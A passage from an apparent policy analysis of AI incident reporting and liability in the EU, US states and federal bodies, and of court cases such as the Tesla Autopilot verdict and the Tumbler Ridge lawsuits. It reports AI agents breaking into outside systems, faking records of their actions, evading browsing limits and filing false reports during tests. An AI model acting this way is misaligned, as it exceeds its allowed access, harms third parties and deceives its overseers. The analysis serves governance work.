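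Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify, in the code or in guidance, how developers should report serious incidents that arise before release. Lagodinsky is right that Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act if the broad reading of its exemption is correct, because guidance cannot cancel an exemption in the law. Changing the code would be quicker, and its signatories can promise more than the law requires, including reports on near misses and on internal models. However, a developer that dislikes the new terms could withdraw.

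### The AI Office's powers and staff

On paper, the AI Office has many of the powers METR lacked at OpenAI. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

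Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a company restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and to fine a company that refuses. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from that market. His claim is stronger for internal models, because OpenAI's main model was never on the market and the Commission would have nothing to withdraw. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin gave Soares a more useful suggestion, to restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. But the Commission may have no power to demand that either if Article 2(8) exempts the test.

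The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same limit to companies that ignore information requests or refuse access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for those failures. A misleading answer to the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore bring as large a fine as a breach of the safety rules.

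The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Before the new powers took effect, the office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

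The Hugging Face case gives some idea of the workload. The outside study of OpenAI's agents was a large job even though it left out the company's own conduct. The AI Office would have to examine that conduct too, then do the same at Anthropic while supervising every other large developer. Thirty-six people might manage one such investigation properly, but more likely they will depend on the companies' own answers. That is why an open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, described by Uuk, calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims.

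The Act also requires less of the AI Office than of a national authority. A national authority that receives a report on a high-risk system must act within seven days, but Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond and does not require it to investigate or to warn other possible victims. If OpenAI had reported the message boards in May, the Act would have let the office decide whether to tell Hugging Face about them.

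## The United States: state reporting laws and federal commitments

Most of the developers whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026 are American, yet no US federal law clearly requires them to report the break-ins. Three states have passed binding reporting laws that define an incident very narrowly. The White House has collected promises from the companies, and the federal definition of an incident is much broader, but compliance is voluntary.

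### Three laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. All three require these developers to report any "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that they define the term identically.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
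|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, defined by money and computing power | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | DIGIT, an oversight office that the law creates | A state agency |
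| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

California's computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' penalties are small compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

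Amendments weakened SB 53 before it became law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The bill kept its protection for employees who report certain risks, which could matter when staff notice a problem and their managers proceed anyway.

An incident qualifies in any of four situations:

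- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law sets this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

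The report itself can be very short. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's threshold

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three situations were easy to rule out because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the situation involving deception.

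In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that OpenAI's agents had arguably used deceptive techniques against their developer, though public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some agents had faked records of their actions, which strengthens this part of the argument. Snow gave his answer 16 days before those findings came out. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply either, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sealed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

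The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and an attack that does limited harm falls far short of 50 deaths. Snow's reading of the text is probably correct, but the definition is flawed. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack nobody ordered is arguably the kind of evidence the law should cover. The definition also makes a developer decide whether an incident shows catastrophic risk in order to know whether it must report, although officials need the report to make that judgement themselves.

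SB 53 does cover internal use through a separate requirement. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But what the state receives depends on what the company chooses to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, if a duty to report arises only from an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

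The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but probably not the hijacked German wiki. It would certainly exclude the message boards inside OpenAI's own network, which were the best early warning.

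California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, so OpenAI may still have to answer the state's questions even though it had no duty to report.

### Deadlines for the Medicare breach

If OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal had counted as a critical safety incident, the reporting deadlines would have started running by 12 August at the latest, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by then.

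California's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, their 72-hour deadlines would have passed on 15 August, 26 days before the email. If the breach had put lives at imminent risk, California's 24-hour deadline would have passed on 13 August.

Meeting any of these deadlines would have done little to help Australia. The reports go to state agencies, and SB 53 does not require a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into. OpenAI could have reported to California on time and still not told the Australian government for weeks. The website would have stayed exposed unless a California official had passed on the warning.

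### Twenty visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted a sensitive form on a real government website during testing. The form was a US visa application. According to Hoefer, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one incomplete application in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

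The August filings are more embarrassing because Anthropic had already begun, on 23 July, to look for tests that reached real systems. It started with hacking exercises, so the search did not initially cover tests that involved filling in forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other, similar behaviour. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their browsing tool. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

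Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, which is fair for the visa forms. The false tip is more troubling, because police could have spent time on it or questioned someone. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved and switched off some of the live web access in its evaluations. None of this conduct came close to meeting SB 53's definition, so Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily.

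The visa forms did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they led the federal government to issue a demand that applied to every developer, probably in part because the website was its own. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

### The accord, the task force and the voluntary practices

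The White House had already reached an agreement with the industry in late September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. On 29 September the White House ordered federal agencies to use the name, but Dirty Static's *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026) notes that the underlying law stayed the same.

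President Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it is not legally binding. A public promise can still have some legal force, because American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices and the Federal Trade Commission has used that prohibition against companies that broke their privacy promises. Vague promises, however, are hard to enforce this way. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force meant to put the accord into practice. The government may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The companies would then help write the standards by which others judge them.

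The task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It has informal leverage, however, because few AI companies want to antagonise defence, intelligence and consumer protection officials at once.

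At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to design a reporting system. Developers are supposed to use it to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards). The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The participants discussed no new laws or rules.

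Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the next day for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They were NIST, which sets technical standards, CISA, which works on civilian cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency. In May, *AI Incident Management*, by NIST staff (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had presented a "sketch" of the problem.

The practices introduce the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An event can qualify even if no outsider is affected. An attacker tricking the agent into misbehaving, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or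 imminent risk of one.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and the Medicare breach fits the definition at least as well. The behavior of OpenAI's agents had met that definition by late May, when some of them first broke through to the internet. If OpenAI had followed these practices, it would have preserved the evidence, established the cause and strengthened its controls before running the agents again. The agencies also offer channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them, but the law doesn't require companies to use these channels or follow the practices.

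### A break-in that nobody intended

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. In the Hugging Face case, the lack of authorisation is easy to show because the agents used stolen logins, but intent is harder to prove. A company can commit a crime, but prosecutors normally have to show that an employee or other human representative had the necessary state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

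A prosecutor might cite the warnings that OpenAI's responders had in June and the company's decision to restart the tests in July. These facts could support an allegation of carelessness, perhaps even recklessness, but they do not establish intent to access another company's computers. One part of the act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if their access was intentional.

The same problem affects the visa forms. Federal law punishes false statements to the government when a person makes them knowingly and wilfully, but apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the applications at the time.

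The act works much better against people who use AI to attack others, because the human supplies the intent. The Justice Department set up a task force on 5 November to police AI fraud and hacking under existing laws, which should suit those cases. To cover accidents, Congress would need to create an offence based on a company's failure to take adequate precautions, like the one Australia is considering.

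A victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant to break in, and Bonta's investigation is still open. Fischer and Presta therefore go too far in concluding that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack.

### What GovAI's recommendations would have changed

GovAI published seven recommendations for American states and the EU in September. The two most valuable would widen mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had something to report in May, regardless of whether the research model was on the market or anyone had died. But wider rules work only if companies have staff who can recognise what needs reporting, and OpenAI's leaders did not grasp what the message board meant.

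GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. With these, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the intruders, and OpenAI could have stopped the agents days earlier. But an agent using stolen logins and unfamiliar servers may leave nothing that identifies its developer. Developers would therefore have to record outgoing traffic themselves, and victims would need someone to ask about it.

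The recommendation to specify which data developers must preserve is well supported. Anthropic could find its January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcripts. A six-month retention rule, like the EU's minimum for deployers of high-risk systems, would have allowed it to delete them a few weeks before that. A year would be a safer minimum for tests with reduced safeguards.

GovAI would require developers to plan repairs, with a follow-up to confirm the repairs and a way to share lessons across the industry. OpenAI's incomplete repair in July supports the case for a follow-up. Sharing lessons could also have helped, because Irregular's tests went wrong in similar ways for several developers. GovAI's remaining proposals are an independent investigation of serious cases and a trial of safe harbours. METR's limited access at OpenAI already supports the case for independent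 investigation.

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. The federal government moved towards this on 12 November, when the Super Intelligence Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is a sharp change from the warning in October, but it is only advice and cannot stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing.

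The safe harbour should apply only to companies that report by a set deadline. Without a deadline, it would have protected OpenAI even for its late email to Australia. It should also cover the report but not the underlying conduct, because otherwise a company could avoid paying for serious harm by reporting it.

### Burden, flooding and self-incrimination

Companies may object that broader reporting would take engineers away from stopping the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple initial notice, a full account after the company has dealt with the problem, and periodic reports for minor events. They would also allow a more relaxed timetable for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. That timetable may be reasonable for reports to a regulator, but it would be a mistake for warnings to victims, whose systems may still be vulnerable, so the law should keep the two deadlines separate.

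Regulators could also receive far more reports of near misses than they can read. Actual intrusions seem unlikely to cause this problem, given how few Anthropic found when it searched its test records. But a model that uses a link shortener to get around a browsing limit might do so thousands of times, and a regulator would learn very little from a separate report of each case. California's quarterly summaries could cover such behaviour in groups, with immediate reports reserved for agents that reach outside systems or evade monitoring.

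Incident numbers would still be hard to compare. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable without common standards for reports and their analysis. They argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend systems that make reporting cheaper. They are also right to criticize thresholds based on computing power, because a modest model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a powerful one without tools.

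Self-incrimination is the most serious objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report would show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to produce evidence against themselves, though their employees do, so a company facing large claims might write less down. A law could make the report inadmissible in court while leaving the underlying logs and messages available to both sides. This would require clear rules on preserving data, so GovAI's safe harbour depends on its less noticed recommendation about records.

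### Since the November elections

Congress has not passed a reporting law since the elections on 3 November. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that American reporting requirements still came largely from the states. The bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board has not become law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, expires in December unless Congress renews it (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Those organisations would have less reason to share information voluntarily if the law's protection ended.

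New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. They will cut the reporting deadline for many developers from 15 days to 72 hours without adding any new kinds of reportable incident. California's new legislature convenes on 7 December and could widen the definition of a reportable incident, using OpenAI's proposal as a starting point. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their laws too if the three states wanted to keep identical wording.

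## Who pays: a Tesla verdict and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The American reporting laws don't compensate anyone. People who suffer a loss usually have to sue, and courts decide their cases mostly with rules that judges developed for cars, machinery and careless professionals. A Florida jury's verdict against Tesla shows how those rules can divide a loss between a company and the person using its product. The lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Canada raise the harder question of whether a developer must pay when a user commits a crime the company might have helped prevent.

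### Negligence, defects and shares of the blame

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused a kind of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen.

Under strict product liability, a maker pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group that supports Tesla, explains that such a claim depends on the product's condition when it goes on sale. The victim still has to prove the defect. For a complaint about design, Florida courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The second test comes close to asking whether the designer acted reasonably, so in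 practice the maker's care often still matters.

When several parties contributed to a harm, comparative fault lets a jury assign each a percentage of the blame. A separate rule determines how much the victim can collect from each of them. If two companies are equally to blame for a $1 million loss and one is bankrupt, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole million from the solvent company, which then has to pursue the bankrupt one for half. Under several liability, the solvent company owes only $500,000 and the victim goes without the rest.

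### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer, brake and accelerate, but Tesla told drivers to keep paying attention. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

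Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee before the trial, WYSU (2025) reports. They also offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025). The refusal was unusual, because most similar cases against the company had been dismissed or settled. Tesla was still settling such cases in September 2026, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) shows.

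The claims that reached the jury concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) summarised the three alleged design defects: the car let McGee use Autopilot on an unsuitable road, it did too little to make him pay attention, and its automatic emergency braking did not respond to vehicles parked off the road.

Tesla replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a podcast after the trial that the car's computer had detected the end of the road and the parked vehicle but did not warn McGee or apply the emergency brakes.

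These accounts are compatible. McGee caused the crash by looking away, and Tesla could have contributed by selling a system that made looking away seem safe. The jury seems to have seen it roughly that way.

### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It also set compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses, in this case their pain and suffering. Tesla owes 33% of those damages.

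| Plaintiff | Jury's valuation of the harm | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's father | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. These apply to Tesla alone, so its 33% share of the fault does not reduce them. With the earlier $42.57 million, the total is $242.57 million, which news reports round to $243 million.

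The rule on joint liability can matter as much to a victim as the jury's percentages. McGee's 67% share is $86.43 million, which few private drivers could pay. The plaintiffs cannot collect it from Tesla because Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such cases in 2006. Under that rule, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, minus any credit for McGee's settlement, and would have borne the risk that McGee could not pay.

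### The appeal and the size of the punishment

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting the company in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief for Tesla the same month, lists the appeal as pending.

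The appeals court could order a new trial, or change the bill in several ways:

| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
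| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | Nothing |

The second row comes from a Florida law that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs apply the limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla applies it to the $42.57 million that the court ordered it to pay. Tesla has the better argument, because the statute refers to damages "awarded", and in a 2023 tobacco case the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the reduced compensatory figure. The third row is based on the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensatory damages are already large, punitive damages may not be allowed to exceed them.

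Whether Tesla should pay punitive damages is less clear. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, at a level comparable to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation sees a tension between this requirement and a case tried only on strict liability, where the plaintiffs did not have to prove fault. It also argues that a company that followed industry standards and improved its warnings cannot have been that reckless. A Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in an earlier Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly for those reasons. Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom concluded before the trial that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" in how Tesla developed the product.

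Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. Bloom sanctioned Tesla for this in October 2025. But according to Tesla, she had ruled at trial that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, since nothing the company did with the data after the crash could have caused it. Tesla attached to its motion a transcript of the podcast in which Cummings said she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the data. Her opinion doesn't prove what the jurors were thinking, but it supports Tesla's argument that they punished it for the wrong thing. An AI developer that conceals its logs deserves a penalty, but a separate court sanction would be easier to defend on appeal than punitive damages awarded for the concealment.

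The Chamber's brief objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Developers of AI models could use the same argument, since several of them ran hacking tests with open internet access or without live monitoring. American courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. If industry custom were a complete defence, developers could set their own legal standard by all neglecting the same precautions.

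Florida's legislature also considered a bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

The verdict matters for AI incidents because the jury held the maker partly responsible even though a human made the more obvious mistake. In the Uber case in Arizona, only the safety driver was criminally liable, but civil law allowed the Florida jury to assign most of the fault to the driver and still make the company pay.

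### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge user

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in north-eastern British Columbia killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, almost eight months earlier, after its monitoring software flagged conversations about violence and staff reviewed them. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that some employees had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided against it because the conversations did not meet its threshold at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting, when it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

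OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for contacting the police and says it would have reported the account under the new rules. Altman apologised to the town in April.

Victims' families began to sue in the spring, and lawyers for people who witnessed the attack announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Hitchins (2026) reported in *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel* that the province had retained law firms in both countries in July. The province filed its own lawsuit in California on 21 September.

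British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the police about the user's activity. Its central allegation is that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had also refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The case is at an early stage, and its outcome will depend heavily on those conversations, which the court can order OpenAI to produce.

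### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

People generally have no legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. A bystander who hears a stranger threaten to attack a neighbour can usually walk away without being liable. The main exception is for people in a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean telling the victim or the police.

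OpenAI can argue that it is nothing like a therapist. It doesn't examine its users or have a professional's training in judging who is dangerous, and it had no relationship with the people who died. The plaintiffs can reply that staff had read this user's conversations and considered them serious enough to ban the account. Unlike a typical bystander, OpenAI also had an established procedure for referring users to the police. Californian courts have recognized special relationships outside medicine, for instance between universities and students in their classrooms. Recognizing one between a company and each of its hundreds of millions of users would be a much bigger step, but a court could limit the duty to cases where the company's staff have identified a credible threat.

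Foreseeability may be the most difficult issue for the families. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* knew of a threat to an identifiable woman. If the Tumbler Ridge conversations described violence without a target, place or date, OpenAI will argue that nobody could have predicted this attack eight months later. A message that named the school would greatly weaken that defence. The ban helps the families only somewhat, because a company may reasonably ban an account for violent content without believing that the user will act on it.

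The attacker's decision to kill gives the defendant a separate defence, because a deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm. It normally doesn't if the danger of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless, so this defence also depends largely on foreseeability.

OpenAI could also question whether calling the police would have changed anything. Police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. OpenAI can argue that officers already knew enough to act, though the province can answer that they lacked the information in the conversations. A court would also normally require proof that a call would probably have prevented the harm, not just that it "could have prevented" it.

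Privacy is a good reason for restraint, but it is weak as a complete defence. Canadian privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The law doesn't require disclosure, however, and a threat with no date might not count as an emergency. Under a broad duty to warn, companies afraid of lawsuits would report novelists, angry teenagers and people who talk to a chatbot because they don't want to talk to anyone else, and the police would have to sort through the reports. But OpenAI's staff had already singled out this account, so the company's lawyers cannot rely much on the difficulty of finding it.

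A narrow duty to report would be better than either extreme. It would apply once trained staff had reviewed an account and found a credible threat of serious violence, even if the attack did not seem imminent. The law should also protect a company that reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's revised policy is close to this, which makes it harder for the company to call such a rule unworkable.

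### How much OpenAI could owe

The amount a defendant pays depends partly on which country's law the court applies. In California, a defendant found liable can be made to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own percentage of the damages for grief or pain.

Suppose a family sues in California with economic losses of $1 million and non-economic losses of $20 million, and a jury finds OpenAI 10% responsible and the attacker 90%. OpenAI would owe the full $1 million and a tenth of the $20 million, for a total of $3 million. In British Columbia, each wrongdoer is liable to a blameless victim for the whole loss. But Canadian courts limit damages for pain and suffering to less than C$500,000 per person, which gives Canadian families a good reason to sue in California.

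The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion face a different obstacle, because OpenAI's agents injured nobody. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income because their property had not been damaged. Hugging Face is in a better position because the agents entered its servers and it had to repair its systems. Its customers would have more trouble proving a loss if the agents never touched their data.

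### Three ways to share a $100 million loss

For AI, lawmakers could keep liability based on fault, make the developer strictly liable, or copy nuclear law, which places all liability on one company and requires it to carry insurance.

Suppose a courier firm uses an AI agent to arrange its deliveries. When the agent is blocked, it breaks into a hospital group's booking system and wipes it, costing the hospitals $100 million. A court finds the developer 60% at fault, for releasing a model that works around obstacles, and the courier firm 40% at fault, for giving the agent too much access. The hospitals did nothing wrong, and the courier firm has only $10 million. Suppose also that the channelling law makes the developer the liable party, caps its liability at $80 million and requires it to carry insurance for that amount.

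| Rule | Developer or its insurer pays | Courier firm pays | Hospitals are left with | Hospitals are left with if they cannot prove fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, several liability | $60m | $10m of the $40m it owes | $30m | $100m |
| Fault, joint and several liability | $90m | $10m | Nothing | $100m |
| Strict liability on the developer | $100m | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Channelling to the developer | $80m | Nothing | $20m | $20m |

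Fault-based liability gives both companies a reason to be careful. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that the evidence of what went wrong is mostly in the developer's records. Australia had to rely on OpenAI to understand the Medicare breach, and the hospitals would be in the same position without a court order.

Under strict liability, the hospitals would still have to show that the agent caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. The developer would include the expected cost of accidents in its price. The courier firm could then become careless at the developer's expense, unless its contract with the developer let the developer recover some of the money. Strict liability also fails if the developer cannot pay. OpenAI could easily pay for a loss of $100 million, but the same loss could bankrupt a small company, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any developer.

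Channelling deals with that problem in advance. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault. Victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and the law usually limits how much it owes. The conventions also normally give jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the accident happened, so victims abroad know where to sue.

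The United States reaches a similar result under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Others can be legally liable, but the operator's coverage pays for them. Each plant site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool could suit AI, where a handful of companies build the most capable models, and it would give each company a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

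The researcher Cristian Trout proposed something like this in 2024. Developers would have limited, strict and exclusive liability when their models cause a catastrophe, and would be required to carry insurance. Exclusive liability suits the break-ins of 2026 well, because OpenAI was running its own agents and was both developer and deployer. It suits the hospital chatbot less well, because a hospital that ignored complaints about dangerous advice would pay nothing, although it was best placed to notice them. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable. The closest equivalent here might be the hospital, but few hospitals could insure against every failure of a general-purpose model.

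The limit on liability can also leave victims without full compensation. If the agent in the example had caused $400 million of damage, the hospitals or the taxpayer would have had to cover the remaining $320 million. Japan does not limit a nuclear operator's liability, but it required only 120 billion yen of financial security for a plant like Fukushima. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the plant's owner could pay only because the state advanced the money.

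Insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are, but AI has little loss history. Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Mandatory incident reporting would give insurers some of the data they lack.

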